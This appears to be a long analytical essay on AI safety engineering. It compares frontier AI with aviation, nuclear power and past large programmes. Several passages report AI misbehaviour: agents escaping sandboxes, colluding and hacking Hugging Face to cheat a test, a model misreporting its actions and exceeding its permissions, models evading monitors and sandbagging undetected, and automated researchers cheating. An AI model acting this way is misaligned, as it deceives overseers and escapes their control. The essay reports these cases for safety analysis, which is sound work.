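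Developers could reply that the failure reflects a lack of effort, because they had never seriously trained their models in judgement. The result would be much stronger evidence if a company had tried, for example by paying experts to grade many thousands of research plans and training its models on the grades. If ten times as much of that training barely improved the agents' papers, that would be good evidence that researchers still lack a basic idea.

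## Can it be built to the safety standards of other engineering?

People can learn to build a machine before they learn to make it safe. The first jet airliner, the de Havilland Comet, entered service in 1952, and two Comets broke up in flight in early 1954. Investigators put a whole fuselage in a water tank and raised and lowered the pressure until the cabin split, which showed that repeated flights had weakened the metal. Manufacturers designed later airliners to withstand repeated changes in pressure.

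David Robinson, who oversaw OpenAI's safety reports for 12 launches before he resigned, thinks AI companies can no longer safely learn by releasing models and fixing problems afterwards. In *The Atlantic*, he wrote that this practice at OpenAI "guarantees periodic failures", according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Safety Lead Quits, Warns Company's Culture Is ‘Broken’*. He wants the companies to work more like nuclear power plants or busy airports, with enough redundancy that one human error doesn't lead to disaster, as Engadget's *Former OpenAI employee says AI should be regulated like nuclear power plants* reports.

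### Five demands

Those industries expect a new design to have a specification, known failure modes, safety margins, and independent tests, and they expect any failures to be ones that people can survive and study.

An airliner's specification sets how much it may weigh, how slowly it can fly before it stalls and what must happen if an engine stops during take-off. Engineers can trace each requirement to particular parts or lines of code and test them. AI companies also write down what they want. OpenAI's *Safety Systems* page describes the company's Model Spec as an account of intended behaviour, organised around core values and human oversight. But nobody can identify the numbers inside a model that produce the behaviour described in a given sentence of the document, so developers can only compare the model's behaviour with what they intended.

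Aircraft engineers also list the ways each part can break and work out what would follow. AI developers mostly add to their list of failures after something has gone wrong. The best-known failure is reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score in a way its developers didn't intend. Researchers have known about it for at least a decade. METR has documented dozens of cases of agent misbehaviour across all the major AI companies, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

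American rules require a wing to carry one and a half times the heaviest load engineers expect it to meet in service. In 1995 Boeing bent the wings of a test 777 upwards until they broke, at 154 percent of the heaviest expected load. A margin like this depends on knowing the breaking point. Nobody knows how capable a model can become before the methods of controlling it fail, so a developer can't tell how close its newest model is to that limit.

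A regulator must certify an airliner before it carries passengers. Frontier AI has skilled outside testers, but they can't always block a release. Britain's AI Security Institute tested GPT-6 Astra before OpenAI released it, but OpenAI didn't need the institute's permission.

Finally, engineers try to make failures survivable. When part of the core melted at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, the containment building kept in almost all the radioactive material, and the industry used what it learned to change its training and control rooms. AI companies have also had a serious failure to study.

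### Investigating the July attack

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of several models, mainly an internal research model. It ran each agent in a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer, and tried to cut them off from the internet and from one another. The agents got around both restrictions, pooled their work and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

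OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes the attack largely to cheating. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that none of the company's models had ever solved. Those 198 made up 93 percent of the tasks that the agents discussed with each other. Agents rarely gave up, even on hopeless tasks, and some adopted goals that other agents passed to them. Other agents refused to take part, and one called what it saw "clearly unethical".

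The outside investigators reached a similar view. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that agents found a way to cheat on the whole test within four hours, then spent days trying to make the scoring program accept it. OpenAI's version of that program didn't include the check the agents were trying to bypass, so the attack on Hugging Face didn't improve their scores.

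OpenAI had monitoring software that might have caught the agents, but it wasn't running on this test. The company says the system it had in place by August would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach. That estimate may be generous, because OpenAI had already improved its monitors with knowledge of this incident. In late May, an OpenAI team had also seen agents communicating and reaching the internet. The people who handled a related security incident on 5 July didn't understand what this meant, and testing resumed. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several warnings that the company missed or failed to act on.

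OpenAI published a 37-page technical report, and METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety group, published their own 91-page report. Software companies usually disclose much less to the public after a break-in. But OpenAI asked the outside investigators to look only at 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), so their work largely excluded the model's training and the missed warnings in May. Three people spent a total of six days at the company, according to beSpacific's repost of the investigators' report.

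After an American air crash, the National Transportation Safety Board decides what to examine and can demand the evidence. One reader of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior* on the forum LessWrong asked for AI investigators to have the same access and editorial independence, and for the law to require it if companies won't offer it. METR wants companies to log incidents systematically and let independent researchers investigate the worst ones, or at least review the company's own investigation. If a developer chooses which dates investigators can examine, it can exclude the cause of an incident even if it shares everything from those dates.

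### How many trials are enough?

Developers can also look for failures before they happen, by running a model many times. Suppose testers give a model n tasks and see no failures. If its true failure rate is p, and each trial is independent of the others, the chance of n clean trials in a row is

(1 − p)ⁿ

Testers want to rule out any failure rate that would make such a clean record very unlikely, so they set this chance at 5 percent and solve for p. For small rates, the answer is close to

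p = 3/n

If a system passes n trials without a failure, testers can be 95 percent confident that its failure rate is below about 3/n. After 300 such trials, they can be confident that it is below 1 percent. To show that it is below one in 10,000, they need 30,000 trials without a failure, or about 47,000 in total if one trial fails.

That is a lot of tests, but it is feasible. OpenAI ran Astra through a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, according to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026). Zero failures in that many tasks would put the failure rate below one in 18,000. Astra did have failures, though it received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Some other failure rates are much higher than one in 10,000. Anthropic disclosed that Claude Opus 5.5 tried to escape its sandbox in 1.5 percent of test runs, or 150 in 10,000. The rate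 in ordinary work may be lower if the test tempted the model to escape.

Even a failure rate of one in 10,000 would be too high for some kinds of failure. At that rate, a model that did 10 million tasks a day would fail 1,000 times a day. Few people would notice if those failures were wrong dates, but 1,000 break-ins a day would be a disaster.

The bigger problem is that the formula assumes the trials are independent, like coin tosses. In the July test, about 1,200 agents ran in separate sandboxes, but once they could exchange messages, one agent's discovery changed what hundreds of others did. The formula also assumes that the test resembles real use. A model that can detect a test may behave well in all 30,000 trials and differently afterwards.

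Above all, the trials apply only to the model tested. The AI Security Institute ran OpenAI models through simulated hacking exercises and counted how often they carried out a kind of attack nobody had asked for. GPT-5.5 never did, though it was tested in fewer runs. GPT-5.6 Sol did in 6.3 percent of runs and GPT-6 Astra in 29.2 percent, as Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns* reports. The institute tested Astra without OpenAI's usual safeguards, and the model may have noticed that the targets weren't real. Even so, predictions based on GPT-5.5's clean record would have been badly wrong about its successors, and a superintelligence would differ from today's models far more than Astra differs from GPT-5.5.

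Nuclear engineers face a version of this problem. American regulators use a one in 10,000 chance per year as a benchmark for serious damage to a reactor's core. Nobody can run a new reactor for the 30,000 years needed to confirm that rate, so engineers estimate how often each pump, valve and power supply fails, work out which combinations of failures would damage the core, and calculate how likely those are. The method works because people designed the reactor from parts they understand, whereas a trained model has no comparable set of parts.

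### The first attempt

Yudkowsky and Soares are referring to this difference when they say that developers grow AI models. Trial and error might make up for the lack of a design, but Yudkowsky and Soares think developers will lose the chance to use it when they need it most.

As long as a model is too weak to overpower people, its developers can find its faults and retrain it. If a fault led a stronger model to take over, nobody could correct it. Safety methods therefore have to work the first time they are used on a model capable of taking over, even though developers will have tested them only on weaker ones. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this to launching a space probe, which engineers can test on the ground but can't repair once it is far away.

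With most new machines, engineers can try again after a failure. SpaceX lost its first three Falcon 1 rockets, each to a different fault, and reached orbit with the fourth in 2008. The company could not have learned from the first failure if it had killed everyone.

The usual reply is that superintelligence won't arrive in one leap. OpenAI has called the steady growth of AI's usefulness "an advantage for safety", in a passage quoted in a reader's comment on *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*. If each model is only a little more capable than the last, the first one that could take over will closely resemble a model that almost could, which developers will already have studied.

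OpenAI's experience gives this some support. When it gave staff limited access to a model that could work on its own for long periods, the model misbehaved in ways that earlier tests had missed. OpenAI paused the model's internal use and turned the failures into new tests. Improving the model's results on those tests also made it behave better in real work.

OpenAI's decision in September to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra is another example. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that the model was due out in October, but internal tests found that it sometimes misreported what it had done and exceeded its permissions. OpenAI caught these faults before release, which is how the step-by-step approach should work. But the model was also less honest than its predecessor, so developers can't assume that alignment will improve along with ability.

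OpenAI plans to look for the root cause of the problems and then retrain from the same base model, according to Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior*. Finding the cause matters because a company that keeps retraining until a model passes its tests may end up with one that passes but is still flawed. If a test misses a badly flawed model one time in ten, and a company trains and tests five such versions, there is about a 41 percent chance that at least one will pass.

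The step-by-step reply works only if developers can see each failure and survive it. Seeing failures is getting harder. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, it said the model was harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra has more control over what it writes in its chain of thought and is less likely to include anything incriminating. When testers told it to evade monitoring, it could deliberately do badly on a test without getting caught, and it sometimes got past OpenAI's monitors while carrying out sabotage. In November, Altman and Brockman wrote in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* that models had become harder to monitor as they grew more capable.

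OpenAI found no sign that Astra hides secret messages in ordinary text, and most of the worrying results came from tests in which people told the model to hide. In OpenAI's other tests, Astra broke security and safety rules less often than Sol. Astra may both break fewer rules and be harder to monitor. But if violations have become harder to detect, OpenAI can't be sure how much rule-breaking has fallen.

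People survived the July attack, and OpenAI stopped the test runs and locked away the research model's weights. The company called the attack a "warning shot", and for those who favour small steps, it shows that a dangerous ability can appear while people can still respond. Yudkowsky and Soares can answer that people could respond only because the agents weren't capable enough to prevent it. Both sides are right about July, but they disagree about whether smaller failures will also come before later, larger ones. Such warnings are less likely if AI speeds up its own development and the steps get bigger, which is one reason for the waiting periods Amodei proposes.

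A more general objection is that no young technology meets the standards of a mature one. Applying today's aviation rules in 1910 would have grounded every aeroplane, and nobody would have learned how to build a safe one. This is a good reason not to expect a medical chatbot to be as reliable as an airliner. The objection is much weaker for superintelligence, because early aviators mostly risked their own lives and those of a few passengers, while Robinson thinks a major loss of control over AI would do far more harm than a nuclear meltdown.

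### Can AI do the safety research?

If models improve faster than people can study them, AI might help researchers keep up. Chen, Wen and Kirchner tested this idea in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, published by Anthropic. They gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 ten kinds of alignment failure to fix, including deception, reward hacking, leaking private information and flattering users by agreeing with them.

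For each failure, five agents read the research literature, proposed training methods, tried them on a small model and shared the results. They could do this for up to 48 hours. The score for each method was the share of the gap to perfection that it closed:

share closed = (new score − old score) ÷ (1 − old score)

If a model was honest in 60 percent of test cases before training and 90 percent after, the method closed 30 of the 40 percentage points to full honesty, or 75 percent of the gap. Each failure had three to five sets of tests. Chen and colleagues combined the results with a geometric mean, which multiplies the shares together and takes a root, so a method that made no progress on one set scored zero overall. They also rejected methods that made the model noticeably worse at general knowledge, arithmetic or following instructions.

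The agents made progress on all ten failures. Their best methods also worked on a set of tests the agents had never seen, and on models up to 4.7 times larger. When the agents had only one set of tests to optimize for, the improvement didn't carry over to other tests.

For comparison, 28 human safety researchers had up to eight hours each to devise methods. They produced 30 ideas, covering seven of the failures, and the agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven. On deception, the agents closed an average of 85 percent of the gap, while the human proposals averaged 20 percent. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the contest was uneven. The agents could test a method, see the score and try again, whereas the people had to submit ideas without trying them. The agents' result was also the best of roughly 150 attempts. An experienced researcher with the same computers and two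 days to experiment might have done much better. But the agents cost about $4 an hour and the people $150, so a company could afford many more attempts by agents.

Anthropic also tried the method on a model closer to its real products. Claude Sonnet 5 had to correct an early version of the more capable Opus 4.8 that hadn't been through most of its alignment training. In 60 hours it closed 65 percent of the gap, compared with 72 percent for the released version of Opus 4.8, according to *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures*. This is the study's most hopeful result for using weaker AI systems to align stronger ones. Anthropic didn't check whether the improvement would survive heavy reinforcement learning on other tasks, the kind of training that OpenAI thinks encouraged its agents to cheat in July.

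Some of the automated researchers cheated too. A monitor found attempts in 39 of about 1,600 transcripts, or 2.4 percent. The monitor was also Opus 4.8, and it relied partly on the agents writing down what they were doing. Anthropic thinks it caught most of the cheating but warns that this kind of monitoring may not work with future models.

The study shows that AI can quickly and cheaply reduce failures that people have already named and can measure. In the July attack, agents also secretly cooperated across separate tests, which wasn't one of the ten failures. A superintelligence might fail in ways nobody has thought to test, and agents trying to fix those failures would have no score to improve.

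### Safety cases

High-risk industries often ask the builder for a safety case. The UK's AI Security Institute defines this as "a structured argument, supported by a body of evidence" that a system is safe for a given use in a given setting. Anthropic uses the same definition. It thinks a mathematical guarantee of safety is probably out of reach, but would ideally like a safety case to put an upper limit on the probability of catastrophe.

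Aerospace, nuclear and chemical engineers have used safety cases for decades, and *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) calls on AI developers to rethink their own safety cases with that experience in mind. After a fire on the Piper Alpha oil platform killed 167 people in 1988, Britain began to require a safety case for every offshore installation. The operator has to explain why the platform is safe, not just show that it followed someone else's rules.

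On 29 September 2026 OpenAI published guidelines for safety cases covering reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which its agents had learned unwanted behaviour. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* describes three parts: alignment training, containment and monitoring. Together, they could support an argument that a model is unlikely to attempt anything dangerous, that it couldn't get out of its sandbox if it tried, and that staff would notice and stop it in time, though all three claims would have been false in July.

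Each part needs its own evidence. For alignment, OpenAI wants developers to remove training tasks that reward cheating and to track how often a model recognises that it is being tested. For containment, developers should have advanced models attack the sandbox so that staff can find and close gaps. For monitoring, they should keep records that no agent can alter, and use a system that can automatically pause a run and alert someone on call. The programs that grade a model shouldn't see its chain of thought, because a model penalised for writing down a bad plan might learn to leave it out.

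OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says that by 18 November the company had introduced safety cases and believed that companies should train frontier models with no live internet access. OpenAI relies on several layers of protection so that one can fail without causing harm. How much this helps depends on whether the layers fail independently. If a sandbox and a monitor each independently miss one dangerous attempt in 100, only one in 10,000 gets past both. But a model clever enough to break out of the sandbox may also be clever enough to fool the monitor, in which case close to one attempt in 100 could get past both.

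The September guidelines don't cover how staff or customers use a finished model. OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and says they are hard to make as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of ability brings new complexity. Mowshowitz, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, doubts the plan would be enough but thinks it would be far better than current practice if OpenAI carried out all of it.

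A safety case can also be bad. In 2006 a British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire and exploded over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. The aircraft had a safety case, but a later review found it full of errors, partly because the people who wrote it had assumed from the start that the aircraft was safe.

The best protection against that is a sceptical reader who can say no. A British nuclear operator has to satisfy a regulator that can refuse it a licence. OpenAI's safety decisions may go to its own Safety Advisory Group, overseen by a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to set up a shared standards body by early 2027. It could give their safety cases a more independent reader, though the three companies would be its founders.

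## What earlier large programmes do and do not show

People who want a planned effort to build superintelligence often point to the atomic bomb and the Moon landing. In both cases a government chose a goal that nobody had reached, funded the work and succeeded within a decade. The US Energy Secretary, Chris Wright, called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2" in February 2025, as Gibbons (2026) notes in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*.

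Two other programmes get less attention but are just as relevant. The Human Genome Project, which sequenced human DNA, had a private competitor. ITER, an experimental fusion reactor in France, has seven members, including the United States, China and Russia.

| | Manhattan Project | Apollo | Human Genome Project | ITER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Years | 1942–46 | 1960–73 | 1990–2003 | 2007 to at least 2039 |
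| Cost in today's money | About $33 billion | About $150 billion | About $6 billion | At least $25 billion |
| Peak share of US output | 0.4% | 0.4% | Under 0.01% | Does not apply |
| Leader | US Army | NASA | US agencies and Britain's Wellcome Trust, with public laboratories elsewhere | Seven members: the EU and six countries |
| Principles known at the start? | Yes | Yes | Yes, but the method was slow and expensive | Fusion, yes; how so large a reactor would behave, only partly |
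| Result against schedule | Bomb tested in July 1945, at about 15 times the first cost estimate | Landing in July 1969, five months before the deadline | Finished two years early, with about 92% of the genome | First operation planned for 2016, now for 2034 |

The costs and shares for the bomb and Apollo come from Stine's 2009 report for Congress's research service, *The Manhattan Project, the Apollo Program, and Federal Energy Technology R&D Programs*. The report uses 2008 dollars, and the table raises its costs by 50 percent because US prices have risen by about that much since. ITER's total cost is uncertain because its members supply many of the parts. In 2018 the US Energy Department estimated it at $65 billion, which ITER disputed.

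Officials first expected to spend about $148 million on the Manhattan Project from 1942 to 1944, but it had cost $2.2 billion by 1946. According to Stine, congressional leaders gave the War Department what amounted to a "blank check" in 1944 while knowing almost nothing about the work.

Apollo shows that a programme in a race can pause for safety. After a fire on the launch pad killed three astronauts in January 1967, NASA flew no crews for more than 20 months while engineers redesigned the capsule, and it still met President Kennedy's deadline. Work on the rockets continued in the meantime, so this was closer to Amodei's pacing than to a halt. NASA's engineers could also take the burnt capsule apart and find out what had fed the fire, an advantage that AI developers often lack.

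ITER shows how slow shared control can be. Members make parts at home so that their own industries learn how, and some of those parts did not fit together. The arrangement has proved durable, though, and Russia is still a member despite its war in Ukraine. An outside body can also stop part of the work, as France's nuclear regulator did in 2022 when it refused to let ITER continue assembling the reactor vessel until it had answered questions about safety. Private companies such as Commonwealth Fusion Systems hope that, before ITER starts operating, they will get more energy out of fusion than they put into the fuel. Rivals could overtake a slow international AI project in the same way if they were free to carry on.

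### What the companies spend

Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta plan to spend about $725 billion on buildings and equipment in 2026, Tom's Hardware reported after their first-quarter results. Amazon and Alphabet have since raised their plans. The US economy produces roughly $32 trillion a year, so the four companies' spending is equivalent to

$725 billion ÷ $32 trillion = 2.3 percent

of national output. That is more than five times the share that either the Manhattan Project or Apollo took in its peak year.

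The comparison overstates how much is going into superintelligence. Some of the money pays for warehouses, ordinary cloud computing and data centres abroad, and four competitors are spending it separately. Amazon plans to spend about $220 billion, or 0.7 percent of US output. If half of that is for AI, Amazon is spending nearly the same share of output as the Manhattan Project did at its peak, but it rents much of the computing power to customers who aren't working on superintelligence.

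### The training run a state could buy

*How big could an "AI Manhattan Project" get?* (Berg and Ho, Epoch AI, July 2025) estimates the largest training run that a US government programme could carry out by the end of 2027. It assumes that the programme pools the private sector's chips and spends for three years at the rate of the large wartime and space programmes.

| Input | Value | Reason |
|---|---|---|
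| Budget | $244 billion a year | 0.8% of US output, NASA's share at the peak of Apollo |
| Part that buys hardware | 0.8 | Other costs take the remaining fifth |
| Three years of purchases | 1 + 1.3 + 1.3² = 3.99 | Each year a dollar buys 30% more computing power |
| Speed per dollar | 2.2 × 10¹⁰ operations a second | Price and speed of Nvidia's H100 chip |
| Less precise arithmetic | 2 | Chips run twice as fast with shorter numbers |
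| Useful share of full speed | 0.4 | Chips are partly idle during training |
| Length of the run | 8.64 million seconds | 100 days |

The first three inputs give a stock of chips worth about $780 billion at 2025 prices. Multiplying all seven gives 1.2 × 10²⁹ operations. The result is proportional to the budget, so using the 0.4 percent that Stine gives for Apollo alone would halve it.

Berg and Ho checked this against Nvidia's sales. If the existing trend continued, a project that took most of the AI chips in the United States would have the equivalent of about 27 million H100s. They estimate that this would allow a training run of roughly 3 × 10²⁹ operations, although the speed assumptions in the table give about 1.9 × 10²⁹. Their headline figure is 2 × 10²⁹, which is 10,000 times the compute used to train GPT-4 and 500 times that of the largest run at the time. Epoch AI had already estimated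 in *Can AI scaling continue through 2030?* that a run of this size would probably be possible by 2030, so the state programme would bring it forward by two or three years.

Berg and Ho also estimate that the chips would need about 7.4 gigawatts of electricity, more than New York City uses on average. American companies already planned to open 8.8 gigawatts of new gas-fired power stations in 2027, and the government could use emergency powers to direct that electricity to the project. They estimate that the power stations would cost about $8 billion, which is small compared with the budget for chips.

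The budget in this estimate, $244 billion a year, comes to $732 billion over three years, and the four companies plan to spend about that much in 2026 alone. But nobody has announced a training run of 2 × 10²⁹ operations. Epoch AI's September 2026 ranking put the largest operating AI data centre, xAI's Colossus 2, at about 946 megawatts, an eighth of the power such a run would need at a single site.

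A state programme's main contribution would therefore be to combine the companies' chips. Berg and Ho estimate that this would give the largest project four to five times as much compute, or about a year's normal growth, even if the government added no money. They warn that progress might still be slower than the extra chips would allow, because developers have to test each increase in scale with smaller runs first. By the Chinchilla formula, 10,000 times as much compute would cut the reducible part of a model's loss to about a quarter, though the formula can't predict what the model could do.

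### A clear end point

Critics of comparing AI with nuclear weapons often object that AI has thousands of uses, whereas a bomb has one. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025), a review of 43 works, replies that a comparison can be useful even where it does not hold. It is useful to find out that a nuclear policy would not work for AI, but doing so requires checking which features the two technologies share.

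The older programmes had goals that people could check. Martin and Halina point out in *Five Ways AI Is Not Like the Manhattan Project* that everyone on the project knew after the first bomb test that it had succeeded. The essay dates from about 2019, and its claim that nobody spends comparable sums on AI is now badly out of date. Its point about recognising success has lasted better, since companies still disagree about what would count as AGI.

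Stine's third case, US government energy research after the 1973 oil crisis, had no single clear goal. The government spent $118 billion (in 2008 dollars) on it over 35 years, almost as much as on the bomb and Apollo together. It wanted energy that was varied, commercially viable and clean, and these aims sometimes conflicted. The government was the customer for bombs and Moon rockets, but energy technology had to sell on the open market. In both its goals and its customers, superintelligence looks more like the energy programme than like Apollo.

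*Beyond a Manhattan Project for Artificial General Intelligence* (Chessen and Martell, 2025), the main proposal for an "Apollo" for AI, calls for a public, civilian programme that would spread AI through the economy, fund neglected research methods, improve safety, collect data, build power stations and avoid an arms race with China. Much of this may be good policy, but none of it has a clear point of completion, as Apollo did when the astronauts came home. The paper uses Apollo as a model because the programme was open and earned public trust, rather than because it had a single goal.

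Work can also continue after a project reaches a clear end point. In 1952 the United States tested a hydrogen bomb about 500 times as powerful as the one dropped on Nagasaki. The historian Adam Tooze makes this point in a Financial Times column that Al Bayan published in Arabic. The first atomic bombs could destroy a city, but the danger to civilisation as a whole came with the hydrogen bomb. A project to build AGI could likewise face its greatest danger after reaching that goal.

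### State control from the start

The US government started the bomb project, oversaw it and controlled the technology afterwards. A commentary in Mint calls this the crucial difference from AI. Private companies did much of the work on the bomb, but they weren't working for a share of the profits. DuPont built and ran the plutonium reactors for its costs plus a fee of one dollar.

Tooze's (2026) column *Against historic normalization* argues that political economy separates AI from the Manhattan Project. He traces AI to companies that grew through search engines and advertising, which first paid for it from their own cash and now increasingly depend on Wall Street. He also cites a colleague, Esteban Actis, who observes that stopping the Manhattan Project in 1942 would not have hurt the American economy, while stopping the AI boom in 2026 could cause a crash. Investors, employees with shares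 and governments that want growth all have reasons to oppose a halt, and the bomb project faced no equivalent pressure at the start.

That pressure can develop under state control too. Tooze cites a Brookings estimate that the United States spent about $5.5 trillion on nuclear weapons between 1940 and 1996. Much of the money went to private contractors, who worked hard to keep officials in Washington alarmed. Nationalising AI would change who decides, but the companies that sell chips and data centres would still want the spending to continue.

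State control also gave the people who understood the bomb best little influence over its use. In June 1945 a group of scientists at the University of Chicago wrote the Franck Report, which urged the government not to use the bomb in a surprise attack on Japan and predicted an arms race. Officials used it anyway. Martin and Halina think AI resembles the Manhattan Project only in this respect, since the technical experts who may build it will probably not decide what it is used for.

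Gibbons also compares an American president's power to order a nuclear launch alone with the power of an AI company's head to decide alone to release a model that might eventually harm millions of people. In theory a board can dismiss a chief executive, but it may find out about the decision too late.

Martin and Halina suggest the electricity grid as a better historical comparison. Private companies built it piece by piece, people argued about who should control it, and it needed regulation before it could work on a large scale. The grid fits the spread of AI through the economy much better than the bomb does. It fits the pursuit of superintelligence less well, because an AI system might be able to design a better one, which no power station could do.

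### Secrecy

The Manhattan Project hid its work from Congress and most of its own staff, but Soviet spies still learned of it. Hatz reports that the philosopher Toby Ord uses this spying to argue against leaving most AI safety work until just before a project reaches its goal. Some people propose waiting because researchers will then know what kind of system they are dealing with. Ord argues that even with security as strict as at Los Alamos, the main ideas would leak, rivals would stay close behind, and the leader would have little time for safety.

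Secrecy can also damage an organisation's decisions, because fewer people can point out mistakes, and weaken the trust that countries need to cooperate, according to research by Zaidi and Dafoe that Hatz cites. Another study in her review, by Jeffrey Ding, looked at American efforts to share nuclear safety technology with Russia and China. The more complex the technology, the more each side had to reveal about its own weapons. AI developers would have a similar problem if the best way to explain a safety method was to describe the model it protects.

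The other programmes were much more open. People around the world watched Apollo 11 land on television, and the genome project's laboratories published new sequences within a day. Chessen and Martell think that a secret military programme would make people distrust AI, much as fear of nuclear weapons turned many people against nuclear power. They also doubt that anyone can keep the knowledge behind AI secret, because it has been spreading since 2017. That is probably true of the basic ideas, but a project could still guard its models' weights while publishing its safety research, its goals and its accidents.

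### A rival believed to be ahead

Fear of Hitler drove the Manhattan Project. Many of its physicists had fled Europe, and they wrongly assumed that Germany had a head start. The German programme never came close to a bomb. Allied investigators had found strong evidence of this by late 1944, but the work at Los Alamos went on. Joseph Rotblat was the only scientist to leave the project on moral grounds once it was clear that Germany had no bomb.

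Apollo had a real rival. The Soviet Union had launched the first satellite and the first person into space, and the United States was trying to catch up. In AI, American officials usually describe their country as the leader and worry about losing that lead. A country in front has more time to be careful than one that is behind, unless it is wrong about its position. Chessen and Martell warn that the United States might lose a race that depended on building data centres and power stations, because China builds both very quickly.

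Tallarita (2026), in *Why would anyone build it?*, uses Richard Rhodes's history of the atomic bomb to examine why scientists made something they thought could wipe out humanity. He finds that AI developers give similar reasons, and concludes that someone is extremely likely to build superintelligence if it is possible. But one wartime project is weak evidence for such a confident forecast, and governments have sometimes given up dangerous technologies. In 1969 President Nixon ended the American biological weapons programme, partly because the United States already had nuclear weapons and had little to gain from a cheap weapon that others could copy.

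### A product that does not act by itself

Nuclear bombs, Moon rockets and the sequence of the human genome have no aims, so the programmes that produced them did not have to make them want the right things. A nuclear bomb, for example, stays where people put it until someone uses it or has an accident with it.

Gibbons describes harm from AI as happening after a model is released, when people use it maliciously. Bombs are different because governments don't give warheads to the public. But OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face without a malicious user telling them to. The controls that work for bombs, such as guards, locks and a second person to confirm an order, mainly address human misuse. They would also help prevent the theft of a model's weights, but they don't address a model that tries to escape.

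Before the first atomic bomb test, physicists at Los Alamos also worked out whether the explosion might set fire to the atmosphere, the worst accident they could think of, and concluded from known nuclear physics that it could not. Nobody knows how to do a similar calculation for superintelligence.

### The race to read the genome

The genome project is the closest precedent for a contest between public and private teams. Governments and charities began it in 1990 and planned to finish in 2005. In May 1998 the geneticist Craig Venter announced that a new company, soon named Celera, would sequence the human genome by 2001 for about $300 million. He planned to break the whole genome into fragments, read them, and have computers fit them together.

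The public teams responded by speeding up. Britain's Wellcome Trust doubled its contribution within days, and by the following March the project had promised a working draft in the spring of 2000. Both sides depended on sequencing machines sold by Celera's parent company. Similarly, Nvidia now sells chips to AI companies that are racing each other.

Celera had an advantage in information because the public teams put their data online every day. It could combine their data with its own and charge customers for access to the result. In March 2000 President Clinton and the British prime minister, Tony Blair, said that raw genome data should be free to scientists everywhere. Celera's shares fell by about a fifth that day. The two sides announced their drafts together at the White House in June.

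Competition produced the result sooner, and the public project stopped one company from owning the only copy. The economist Heidi Williams found in *Intellectual Property Rights and Innovation* (2013) that genes that Celera sequenced first and temporarily restricted led to 20 to 30 percent less later research and product development than comparable public genes.

A public AI project could protect people against a private monopoly in the same way, but it could also make the race faster, as the genome project did. Part of the extra speed in 2000 came from publishing a draft with many gaps. The public laboratories spent the next three years filling them, and scientists did not complete the last 8 percent of the genome until 2022. Those gaps harmed nobody in the meantime, but developers might have no chance to correct a faulty superintelligence.

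### How long leads have lasted

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom included a table of how long countries took to match each other's most important military and space technologies. These are four of them:

| Technology | First | Second | Approximate lag | Third |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic bomb | United States, 1945 | Soviet Union, 1949 | 4 years | Britain, 1952 |
| Hydrogen bomb | United States, 1952 | Soviet Union, 1953 | 9 months | Britain, 1957 |
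| Satellite launch | Soviet Union, 1957 | United States, 1958 | 4 months | France, 1965 |
| Human spaceflight | Soviet Union, 1961 | United States, 1961 | 3 weeks | China, 2003 |

The lags depend on what counts as matching the first country's achievement. The first American in space did not orbit the Earth, and no American did until February 1962, ten months after Yuri Gagarin. The Soviet bomb of 1953 was also much weaker than the American one. Even so, the second country was rarely far behind, while the third took between 5 and 42 years.

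Bostrom compares the leading project's lead over its nearest rival with the time it would need to get from roughly human ability to superintelligence. If that took two weeks and the rival was four months behind, the leader would reach superintelligence alone. If it took five years, the rival would have time to catch up, and several others might too. Amodei says that the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, which is at the short end of the lags in Bostrom's table.

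Past lags are an uncertain guide to how long rivals would take to catch up in superintelligence. The United States had the only atomic bombs for four years and didn't use them to stop the Soviet programme, but a future leader in AI might act differently. Spies helped shorten the Soviet delay. Unlike an atomic bomb, a leading AI system might also help design its successor, which would let its owner pull further ahead.

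### The programmes that failed

The Manhattan Project and Apollo are the usual examples of crash programmes because they worked, and judging such programmes by these two alone leaves out the rivals that failed. The Soviet Union also tried to send people to the Moon, with the same physics and the same urgency as the Americans, but its N1 rocket failed on all four test flights. Germany, where scientists discovered fission, never built a bomb.

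Some failures had more to do with politics and prices than with engineering. In 1980 Congress created the Synthetic Fuels Corporation to support large energy projects that private investors thought too risky. It closed in 1986, which Stine attributes to cheaper energy, environmental problems, administrative trouble and a new president who didn't support it. In 1993 Congress cancelled the Superconducting Super Collider, a giant particle accelerator in Texas, after its expected cost had grown to about $12 billion.

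In 1982 Japan's government began the Fifth Generation Computer project, which spent roughly $400 million over ten years on computers that would reason by logic. The project alarmed American officials and helped prompt DARPA to start its own AI programme the following year. Researchers built working machines, but few companies wanted to buy them, and cheaper ordinary computers soon outperformed them.

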